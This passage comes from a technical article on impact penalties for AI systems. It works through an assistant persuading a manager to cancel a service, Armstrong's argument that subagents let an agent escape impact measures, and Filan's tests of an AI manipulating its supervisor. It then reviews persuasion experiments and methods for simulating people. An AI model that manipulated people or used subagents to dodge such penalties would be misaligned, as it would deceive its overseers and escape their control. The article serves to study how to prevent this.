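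The designer still has to predict whether the manager would have cancelled anyway. Suppose the model wrongly puts that chance at 0.8, perhaps because the manager used to complain about the cost. The baseline is then 20 people, and the penalty is 20 if the service ends and 80 if it survives. Sending its five messages lowers the AI's expected penalty from 80 to 50, so with this forecast the penalty gives the AI another reason to persuade the manager.

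### Correcting the message

Suppose that on day 25 the assistant receives new figures showing that its messages overstated the cost. A correction would bring the chance of cancellation back to 0. The table shows the charges under the absolute measure for the original messages and for the correction.

| Baseline and model | Five messages | Correction on day 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, accurate model, rollouts past day 30 | 50 | 50 more |
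| Stepwise, accurate model, seven-day rollouts | 0 | 50 |
| Stepwise, model without persuasion | 0 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, accurate model | 50 (expected) | removes the 50 |

The second row seems the worst. A seven-day rollout is too short to capture the misleading messages' effect on the decision but long enough to capture the correction's effect, so the AI is penalized only for the correction. Counting only losses would remove that penalty, but the AI would still have no reason to send the correction and would lose 40 in expected reward by doing so.

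The open door and the red light raised the same problem in earlier sections. The agent is penalized when it sets the harm in motion and then has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna adds that strangers might come in through the open door. That is closer to the manager's case, because the agent has created a situation in which other people do the harm.

Penalizing each step separately also penalizes balanced advice. Suppose the assistant writes a fair report in two parts. The first part, on costs, raises the chance of cancellation by 0.1, and the second, on benefits, lowers it by 0.1. The report has no net effect, but the assistant receives a penalty of 10 for each part, whereas it would receive none for writing nothing.

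Corrections seem to work on people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. A baseline that discourages corrections therefore discourages a useful way to undo false beliefs.

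### The subagent argument

A persuaded person resembles a subagent that the AI has recruited instead of built. Stuart Armstrong argued in two forum posts of 2020 that subagents defeat the stepwise baseline. The first, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, gives the core of the argument. If the agent does nothing, the actual state and the stepwise baseline state are the same, so in a world without chance events

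$$d(s_t; s'_t) = d\big(I(s_{t-1});\, I(s_{t-1})\big) = 0$$

whatever else is going on. An agent that has built a subagent can stand still forever and pay nothing while the subagent does as it likes. Designers usually count this property as an advantage. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives it as one of the reasons for choosing the stepwise baseline.

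The agent still has to build the subagent without incurring much of a penalty. Armstrong's second post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, gives a gridworld example. A robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The attainable utility penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, getting some robot onto a red button. The first robot assembles a second one and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During those two turns, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before. Its measured abilities haven't changed, so it incurs no penalty for building the second robot or switching it on.

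Krakovna replied in the comments that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, whether or not there is a subagent. With inaction rollouts, the designer can choose auxiliary goals that a subagent is bound to affect, without having to define what a subagent is. Her example is a goal that rewards any state except the one before the subagent existed. The world changes if the agent builds a subagent and then does nothing, but would have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing from the start, so the agent is penalized for building it.

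Armstrong accepted that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an initial inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does, but he thought two problems remained. First, the penalty had limited what the agent could do, and now limits only what the subagent actually does. The subagent can't press the red button, but it can stand next to it, ready to press. Second, the penalty for building the subagent has to be larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the task. The agent incurs no penalty afterwards, and a clever subagent can control its effects very finely, so building one might be the least penalized way to get anything useful done.

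Krakovna agreed that the agent might gain from the switch. In the earlier winding road example, a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the driver for every turn of the wheel, and a subagent driving instead would avoid those repeated penalties. She called this a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

Armstrong also found a case where an agent gains nothing by using subagents. If the designer uses the initial inaction baseline and measures facts about the world, such as the number of people with a service, instead of the agent's own abilities, the penalty doesn't depend on who changed those facts.

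### How far the argument applies to people

The zero-penalty step applies unchanged to people. If the assistant convinces the manager and then stays silent, a stepwise penalty is zero on the day of the cancellation. Whether the AI escapes the penalty therefore depends on how heavily it was penalized for its messages.

Armstrong's analysis also shows which people would be most useful to an AI with an attainable utility penalty. If a subagent obeys every order, its abilities count as the agent's own and increase the penalty, so the agent gains from a subagent that it doesn't fully control. A manager who does whatever the assistant asks would therefore raise the penalty, but a manager who has come to believe firmly that the service is a waste of money, and who no longer listens to the assistant on the subject, would not. Armstrong notes that the subagent could even be a boulder that the agent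 has set rolling, although it makes no sense to ask what a boulder would do if it wanted to press the red button.

Krakovna's remedy is harder to use with people because it relies on the gridworld staying unchanged when the agent does nothing. An office leaves its starting state within seconds whether or not the assistant has written to anyone, so a goal that rewards any change would be satisfied in both rollouts. The designer needs an auxiliary goal that depends on the manager's decision, and computing the penalty then requires a forecast of that decision with and without the messages. Unlike a subagent, the manager also exists in the rollout where the assistant does nothing, and may be about to cancel the service anyway.

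In other ways, people are less useful to an AI than machines. A person can refuse, change their mind, or report the conversation. The assistant also can't program the manager to wait two turns and then act. An accomplice who knows the plan could follow such an instruction, so this last limit applies mainly to people who don't realize the AI is using them.

One reader of Armstrong's second post thought that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish between people and subagents. If the designer simply removed the comparison with doing nothing, the AI would have an incentive to stop any person from becoming too good at one of the auxiliary goals. In the reader's example, Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and who is responsible depends on Carl's age, among many other things. The reader expected a robust penalty to need such details. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility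 a distraction and pointing to evidence that simple measures also work in complex environments. That evidence comes from simulations without human persuaders or listeners, so it has little relevance to the manager.

### How far AI moves people

The manager in the example, who moves by 50 percentage points after five messages, is more persuadable than the people in recent experiments. The effects in those experiments vary a great deal with how the AI persuades.

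*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. It covers four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

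The AI systems moved people about 14 points more than the control conversation did. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, champion debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not close the gap for the debaters. Limiting the AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, instead of nearly 300, did close it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all conditions the number of claims predicted well how persuasive the conversation was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart.

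The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

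In these experiments, people had agreed to sit through a conversation on a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

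If the manager responded as these people did, the assistant would receive a penalty of 1 for eight weeks of hints and 21 for one open argument just before the decision. A model that ignores persuasion would be nearly right about the hints but badly wrong about the argument. So the model has to take into account the kind of conversation, not just whether the AI and the manager were in contact.

The fading also affects how long the rollouts should be. If the manager decided ten months after the five messages, and the influence faded as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, the added chance of cancellation would be about 0.07 instead of 0.5. A model that assumed lasting influence would set the penalty at 50 when it should be 7. This suggests that rollouts of a few weeks would catch most of the persuasion that leads to a decision, since an AI would have to persuade shortly before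 the decision to have much effect. But a decision can last after the opinion behind it fades, as the participants' donations did.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that real-world influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Both are mainly concerned with public opinion, where an AI must first get people's attention, whereas an assistant that writes a manager's briefings already has the manager's attention. Neither experiment studied people who make decisions at work using material an AI prepared, and the effect there could be larger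 than 1 point. A small effect could also matter for an AI with many users, because moving a million people by 1 percentage point changes the answers of 10,000 of them.

### Two opposed tests

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan collected test cases for impact penalties, and two of them concern influence over people. In one, an AI gets a task each day from its supervisor. One evening it works out that tomorrow's task will probably be something drastic, such as starting a new ice age. It could wait or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. In the other, an AI could best achieve its goal by building tiny machines that eat the world, but making a tasty sandwich would be almost as good. It could also say something that makes people build the machines.

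Most people would want the AI to leave the supervisor alone in the first case and to make the sandwich in the second. Turner's trade-off between controlling people and acting through them makes it hard to get both. A penalty that counts what people do in response to the AI gives it a reason to steer the supervisor, while a penalty that leaves this out gives it a reason to get people to build the machines. Filan believed that every published method failed the first test in its default form and that all passed the second.

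One reader objected that a stepwise baseline might pass the first test, and Filan partly came to agree. In a rollout the AI does nothing tomorrow, so there is no ice age whatever the supervisor asks for, and the AI has no penalty to avoid by manipulating anyone tonight. But it can still have a reason to manipulate the supervisor for the reward. Suppose it gets 10 for each completed task, and the penalty is 1 for setting the table and 1,000 for an ice age. If it waits, it will refuse tomorrow's task because of the penalty and get 0. If it steers the supervisor toward lunch, it can set the table and get 9. The AI will therefore have that conversation unless the conversation carries a penalty of more than 9.

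The right answer to the first test may depend on who the supervisor is. If many users have copies of the AI, and nobody would trust any of those users to change the world, some people think the AI should steer them toward smaller requests. Filan thinks that an AI working for a trusted operator, such as a group carrying out a climate project that everyone has agreed on, should almost certainly not do so. He suggests three ways to prevent this, none of which comes from the penalty. Designers could limit the AI's ability to predict its future tasks, limit its ability to manipulate, or build it to accept correction for its own sake.

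The good results on the second test also depend on the AI's model predicting what people will do after hearing the AI's words. If the model ignores persuasion, those words look as harmless as the assistant's messages, and the AI has no reason to prefer the sandwich.

### Combining baselines

One possible remedy is to add the two penalties together, because they depend on different forecasts. The stepwise penalty depends on how the model expects the messages to affect the manager, and the initial inaction penalty depends on what it expects the manager would have done without the assistant. In the example, a model that leaves out persuasion reduces the stepwise part to zero, but the initial inaction part still averages 50 if the model correctly predicts that the manager would have kept the service. If the model instead accounts for persuasion but wrongly expects an 0.8 chance of cancellation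 without the assistant, five messages raise the stepwise part by 50 and lower the initial inaction part by 30. The total penalty still rises by 20, but this no longer outweighs the expected reward of 40.

Adding the stepwise and initial inaction penalties can also give the AI a reason to correct itself, as long as the stepwise part counts only losses. The correction then adds nothing to the stepwise part and lowers the initial inaction part by 50, which is more than the 40 in reward that the AI gives up. If the stepwise part uses the absolute measure, it rises by as much as the initial inaction part falls, and the AI stays silent. But counting only losses can let an AI disable its off-switch, as the earlier gridworld experiments showed, and the initial inaction part may again lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt.

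Krakovna has proposed a different mixture for tasks that give reward only occasionally. It uses the initial inaction baseline, but restarts it from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward, which removes the reason to undo a finished task. If the manager's assistant earns a reward for a finished report after its fourth message, the new baseline starts with a manager who is already 40 points more likely to cancel, and the penalty counts only the last message. Krakovna therefore adds inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end. These would penalize the first four messages, but only with an accurate model of persuasion, so the mixture loses the advantage of the initial inaction baseline.

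### Charging for influence itself

A designer could instead penalize the AI for changing people's minds, whatever they go on to do. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Recommender systems choose what content to show people, and they can raise their scores by shifting people's tastes toward things that are easier to supply. The researchers compared users' tastes with two baselines: the tastes users started with, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed if the system had picked content at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

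All the users were simulated, so the researchers knew their true tastes. The first column below shows engagement measured by the tastes users ended up with, and the next two show engagement with the same content measured by the baseline tastes.

| Recommender trained for the long term | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
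| Penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the software pushed users toward one narrow set of tastes and showed them content that was worthless by their old standards. The penalty mostly prevented this but reduced measured engagement by about 30%.

In practice, nobody can observe a user's true tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained the software against a model of users learned from recorded choices. The penalized version did nearly as well, with a true total of 15.52 against the model's estimate of 15.15. For the version without a penalty, the model's estimate was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the two versions correctly, but its error was much larger for the manipulative software, which is the kind a penalty has to work for. The simulation was also designed to give the software an incentive to manipulate,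 and the researchers don't promise that the results would hold for real people.

This remedy would penalize the assistant for any change in the manager's opinion, including changes for good reasons. If the assistant discovers that the service leaks private data, it should say so, and the manager should probably change their mind. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will also penalize some harmless influence. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. A designer might want to penalize only manipulation, but the manager's change of mind looks the same in both cases. Someone would have to judge the assistant's messages, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor judges of which claims were true.

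### Removing the reason to persuade

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave people's beliefs free to change but stop the AI from gaining anything by changing them. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and people's political beliefs are their example. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out what the delicate part, $Z$, would be under that action. The AI then evaluates each action $a$ by the return

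$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

which is what it would collect by taking $a$ and then following policy $\pi$ if $Z$ behaved as it does under the default. Any reward that depends on having changed $Z$ drops out.

In the assistant's case, the delicate part is the manager's opinion and the default is to send no message. The expected reward of 8 per message came entirely from changing that opinion, so it falls to 0, and the assistant has no reason to send a message to get the cancellation. In the supervisor test, the AI would plan as if the supervisor were still going to ask for the ice age, so changing the supervisor's mind would gain it nothing.

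The method still needs a forecast of what the person would do in the idle world, but a wrong forecast does less damage here. If the model wrongly gives the manager a 0.8 chance of cancelling, the assistant expects a reward of 64 whatever it writes, so it still gains nothing by persuading. Under the initial inaction penalty, the same wrong forecast gave it an extra reason to persuade. The assistant may still plan badly in other ways, such as neglecting a service that it expects to end.

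The remaining difficulty is influence that the AI has no reason to seek. An assistant rewarded for vivid, detailed reports may still turn the manager against the service as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs are fairly stable because most people hear arguments from many sides. The 1-point effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since even a chatbot that was trying to change people's views barely did so in everyday use. But if a manager learns about the service only from the assistant's reports, a careless summary could be enough to change the decision. In that case, it would make sense to keep an impact penalty as well, with a model that includes the effect of the reports.

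## How are people's actions in the idle world simulated?

One way to forecast what people do while the AI is idle is to simulate them. In the grocery example, the AI falls silent on Sunday, and a simulation of the following week goes like this:

1. Describe the starting state. The fridge is empty, no delivery has come and the AI isn't responding.
2. Work out what each person observes. Ana has an email saying that the service has ended, and Ben has seen only the empty fridge.
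3. Draw an action for each person from a model of how people behave. The model might give Ben a 30% chance of going shopping, a 10% chance of trying to restart the service and a 60% chance of leaving it for another day. A random number picks one.
4. Update the world. If Ben shops, the fridge is full and Ana has less reason to do anything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the horizon, here seven days, and count the days without food.
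6. Run the whole thing many times and average the counts.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 computes what Krakovna and colleagues wrote as $I(s)$, the next state when the agent does nothing. With $n$ runs, and $m(\tau_i)$ for the number of days without food in run $i$, the baseline is

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(\tau_i)$$

A designer who prefers to compare outcome by outcome, as Richens and colleagues do, keeps the separate counts instead of averaging them.

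To simplify, suppose the model gives a 30% chance each evening that somebody goes shopping, until somebody does. The average is then $1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots + 0.7^6 \approx 3.06$ days without food. Single runs have a standard deviation of about 2 days, so an average of 100 runs is typically off by 0.2 days and an average of 10,000 runs by 0.02. But if the real chance is 20%, the true average is 3.95 days, and extra runs only bring the estimate closer to 3.06. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports the same pattern for simulated survey respondents, where covering more of the population reduced the variance but not the systematic bias.

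### How small errors grow

A wrong action in step 3 changes the state that the next step starts from. Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each step of picking something the person wouldn't have done. If each error affects only its own step, the expected number of wrong steps in a run of $T$ steps is $0.01\,T$. If the simulated world never gets back on course after the first error, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

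where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and the approximation holds while $\varepsilon T$ is small.

| Steps | Wrong steps if errors are isolated | Wrong steps if the run never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |

Doubling a short horizon roughly quadruples the second figure. Adding people has a similar effect, because each person's action is another chance for error.

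Most real cases probably fall between the two columns. If the model wrongly has Ben forget to shop on Tuesday, he will get hungry and shop on Wednesday, and the error will hardly matter by the weekend. But nothing later in the week corrects the error of having him sign up with a rival service for a year. Language models that play characters over many steps may have another problem. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), an early experiment of this kind, reports that the characters' memory system degraded in long runs and warns that the characters may all come to act alike.

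These errors hurt the initial inaction baseline most. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, an error that is the same in both simulated futures cancels out.

### Copying recorded behaviour

The simplest model of a person is a copy of what they have done before. The designer collects pairs of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$ and chooses the parameters $\theta$ of a model $\pi_\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

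$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A model fitted to records of people's behavior needs no theory of why they act as they do, and it can work well in situations like the recorded ones, but the idle world is often different. For example, a household whose deliveries always arrive has no recorded days with an empty fridge, so the model has to predict what the household would do on such a day from days when the fridge was full.

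The usual test of such a model, on randomly chosen cases kept out of the training data, may not reveal this. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examines models that use a language model to turn a text description into numbers and then predict behaviour from those numbers. It gives the example of a study with three levels of sleep loss, in which people perform worse the less they have slept. If the researchers hold out the middle level, the model can interpolate between the other two. If they hold out the most severe level, the model predicts performance close to that at the middle level, because that description is the most similar text it has seen. In the paper's re-analyses of published data, predictions outside the training range were sometimes very inaccurate or even reversed the true relationship.

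For the household, the equivalent of the severe test is to hold out every day when the fridge is empty. Holding out random days would mostly test how well the model predicts days when nobody needs to shop.

### Inferring what people want

Another approach is to estimate people's goals and assume that they pursue them, with some mistakes. In the noisily rational model, the probability of an action depends on its value $U$ to the person:

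$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{k\,U(a,o)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{k\,U(a',o)}}$$

With $k = 0$ the person chooses at random, and with a large $k$ they nearly always take the best option. $U$ can come from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. This approach is attractive because goals carry over to new situations. For example, someone who wants to eat will presumably still want to eat when the deliveries stop.

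Different goals can explain the same record. Suppose somebody in the household shops on 30% of days when the fridge is half full. A shopping trip is worth 1 on such a day and 4 when the fridge is empty, minus the household's dislike of shopping, $c$, and staying at home is worth 0. The record fits a household that mildly dislikes shopping and chooses carefully ($k = 1$, $c = 1.85$) as well as one that hates shopping and chooses carelessly ($k = 0.2$, $c = 5.24$). With an empty fridge, the first household shops on 90% of days and the second on 44%, so the baselines are 1.1 and 2.2 days without food. We cannot tell which household is the real one from half-full days alone, however much data we have.

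The formula also treats mistakes as random, but the clinic's nurse, who trusts an AI that has gone silent, makes the same mistake every day. The choice is sensible given the nurse's false belief, so the designer has to include that belief in the observation $o$ rather than rely on the noise to produce the mistake.

### Assuming that others are like the AI

An AI that knows nothing about the people around it could start from its own experience. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that imagines swapping places with another agent. It first learns $Q(s,a)$, the reward it can expect from each action in each state. It then constructs the state $s^{emp}$, in which the two have changed positions, and trains a second value function toward the target

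$$y^{emp} = \sigma\, y + (1-\sigma)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s^{emp}, a')$$

where $y$ is the agent's usual target, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\sigma$ a selfishness setting between 0 and 1. At $\sigma = 1$ the agent ignores everybody else.

Bussmann and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld with a robot and a cat that wanders at random. When the two collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but learned more slowly, partly because a harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger. The researchers placed the cat in the robot's imagined view even when the robot couldn't see it, which they acknowledge requires omniscience.

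This method estimates how good a situation is for another agent, not what that agent will do. To get a forecast from it, a designer could assume that the other agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s^{emp}, a)$. That would be wrong even for the cat, which doesn't maximize anything. In the clinic, the designer would be assuming that the nurse behaves as the ordering AI would in the nurse's place, checking the stock constantly and never leaving it to anyone else. The probability $p$ that the nurse notices low stock would then be close to 1, and the baseline would be too high. Bussmann and colleagues make the smaller claim, which seems right, that some rewards, such as avoiding physical harm, may carry over between agents and that the method could serve as a first guess when a robot meets a new kind of agent.

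### Models trained on psychology experiments

A designer could also start from a general model of human choice. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Centaur. It is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The collection covers about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Centaur was trained by imitation, learning to predict each choice from the transcript up to that point.

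Binz and colleagues score a model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what the person actually chose. On participants kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and a set of specialized psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, for the actual choice.

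Centaur also predicted people better than Llama in experiments that were absent from the training data. When a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51 and Llama 0.63 (lower is better). When people chose among three options and the closest training experiments had two, the scores were 0.42 and 0.62. In logical reasoning, a subject deliberately left out of the training data, the scores were 1.65 and 1.92, which means the models typically gave people's actual responses probabilities of 19% and 15%. Neither model predicted people well on this last task.

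The test closest to an idle-world simulation fed Centaur's own choices back into it. In a game with two options, simulated players earned 54.1 points on average and real players earned 52.8. In another game, the simulated players showed the same mixture of learning strategies as the real ones. So Centaur's errors don't always grow as a simulation continues. But Binz and colleagues report this for three laboratory tasks, and a household deciding how to live without a service has far more options.

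Later tests were less favourable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in 30 moral scenarios to alter their meaning substantially. On average, people rated cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him at −2.94, and cutting it off to shave him at 0.48. The language model GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. Schröder and colleagues report notable discrepancies for Centaur too. GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards, and stronger ones may distinguish such cases, but the weakness matters here because an idle world often differs from the actual one by a single fact, such as whether an order went through.

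*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models choose goals, a choice that most experiments leave out. In a game about brewing potions, 175 people decided on each of 144 turns which of six potions to attempt. The researchers ran Centaur and four general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times each on a text version. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either repeated one solution they had found or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were similar. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as university students helped little. The conclusions were the same when GPT-5.4 played the game on screen, as the human participants had. People whose AI has stopped also have to decide which problems to take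 up, so the models' failure to choose goals as people do seems more relevant to the idle world than a wrong answer in a fixed task.

General-purpose assistants may be a poor starting point for simulating people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants. The assistants predicted people worse in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. These effects are small, but training that rewards correct answers seems to remove some human error from the models' predictions. Training on human choices can reverse this, since Centaur did better than its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not been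 trained on.

### Language models playing individuals

A language model can also play a particular person if the prompt describes that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, and they also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which shows how far people agree with themselves. The first results, from 2024, became known for a figure of 85%. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains it as the simulations' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency. The latest revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

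| Prediction for each person | Survey answers correct | Average error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everybody (most common answer, or average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own repeat after two weeks | 79.5% | 0.21 |

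The best simulation reached 92% of the participants' own consistency on the survey. Predicting the most common answer for everyone reached 75%, so the personal information closed about two thirds of the remaining gap. In the games, where people acted instead of describing themselves, it closed none of the gap. The simulated players came closer to maximizing their earnings than real people did.

Binz and colleagues (2026) also found that adding a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the prompt changed the accuracy of predicted choices by at most 0.02 standard deviations. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that richer descriptions made simulated people less distinct from each other, and that age and gender alone predicted behaviour better than detailed customer profiles. Personal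 details seem to help a model predict what people say about themselves more than what they do, and a baseline mostly needs predictions of what they do.

Language models are better at predicting which way a change moves people on average. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones (0.85 in an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, but was lower for a second set of 15 very large studies.

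However, in Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, even though they ranked them well. Suppose telling the clinic's nurse about the silent AI raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.32, and the simulation overstates this effect fivefold. The designer then uses $p = 0.8$. Under the measure that counts only losses, the careless order gets a penalty of 30 instead of 6.

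Combinations of causes are even harder to simulate. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. The effect of an empty shelf on the nurse is an interaction, because it depends on what the nurse has heard about the AI. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might well recover more.

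### Predicting behaviour under new rules

The idle world changes the rules people live under, so the most relevant tests use behaviour under one set of rules to predict behaviour under another. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with three kinds of economic game. A language model read the records of earlier players and scored their traits from 0 to 10, quoting the evidence. Another model then used these profiles to play new versions of the game, with different payoffs or options, that new people had also played. On the paper's scale for comparing the predictions with real play, 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as a second sample of real people would typically come.

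| Game | No profile | One chosen trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Three-way bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Requesting an amount of money | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

In the shared-fund game, the most useful trait was how sharply a person cuts their contributions after others behave badly. This is the most encouraging result so far for a designer, because that one trait carried over to rules people had never played under.

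When Na and colleagues used profiles from the money-request game to simulate the shared-fund game, the score fell to −68.0, far worse than using no profile. The 73.5 in the last row is a score for the overall spread of requests across many versions of the game. When Na and colleagues scored predictions for each version separately, the simulation without a profile did better. So the profiles reproduced how people behave across many rules but did not correctly predict how they respond to a particular change of rules, such as the idle world.

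### Why a good record is not enough

Researchers usually validate a model by showing that it matches people on some questions, and then use it on others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "validate-then-simulate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The approach is reasonable if the new questions resemble the old ones.

In a year of records from the household, late deliveries left the fridge empty on two days. One model predicts that nobody ever goes shopping, and another predicts that somebody shops only when the fridge is empty. The first is right on at least 363 of the 365 days, and the second can do better only on the other two. In the idle world, the first predicts seven days a week without food and the second predicts one. A test on ordinary days can't distinguish the models, and training data that the AI itself has shaped makes this problem worse.

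Forecasting contests have a similar limitation. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast real events, scores each forecast once the answer is known. A common rule is the Brier score, $(f - y)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. But nobody ever learns $y$ for the question "Would the clinic have run out of medicine last week if the AI had been off?", because the AI was on. Two forecasters with identical records could answer 10% and 90%, and no later event would show which answer was better.

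Organizers of a forecasting contest can ask whether a clinic will run out of supplies if the AI stops in March, but they can score the answers only if the AI does stop. If a power cut stops it, the outcome reflects the effects of the power cut as well as the AI's absence. A strong record is still some evidence of good judgment, so a designer would sensibly prefer a forecaster who has one. But it supports the forecast of the idle world only to the extent that the same skills apply there.

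Experiments come closer because they observe people under both conditions. The results of Ashokkumar and colleagues and of Na and colleagues are therefore more informative here than survey accuracy or contest rankings, though none of their experiments took away a machine that people relied on.

### Individuals or totals?

A designer may not need to know what each person does, because chance differences between people mostly cancel in the total. For example, if a grocery service with 10,000 households stops, and each household independently has a 30% chance of shopping on the first day, about 3,000 will shop, with a standard deviation of 46.

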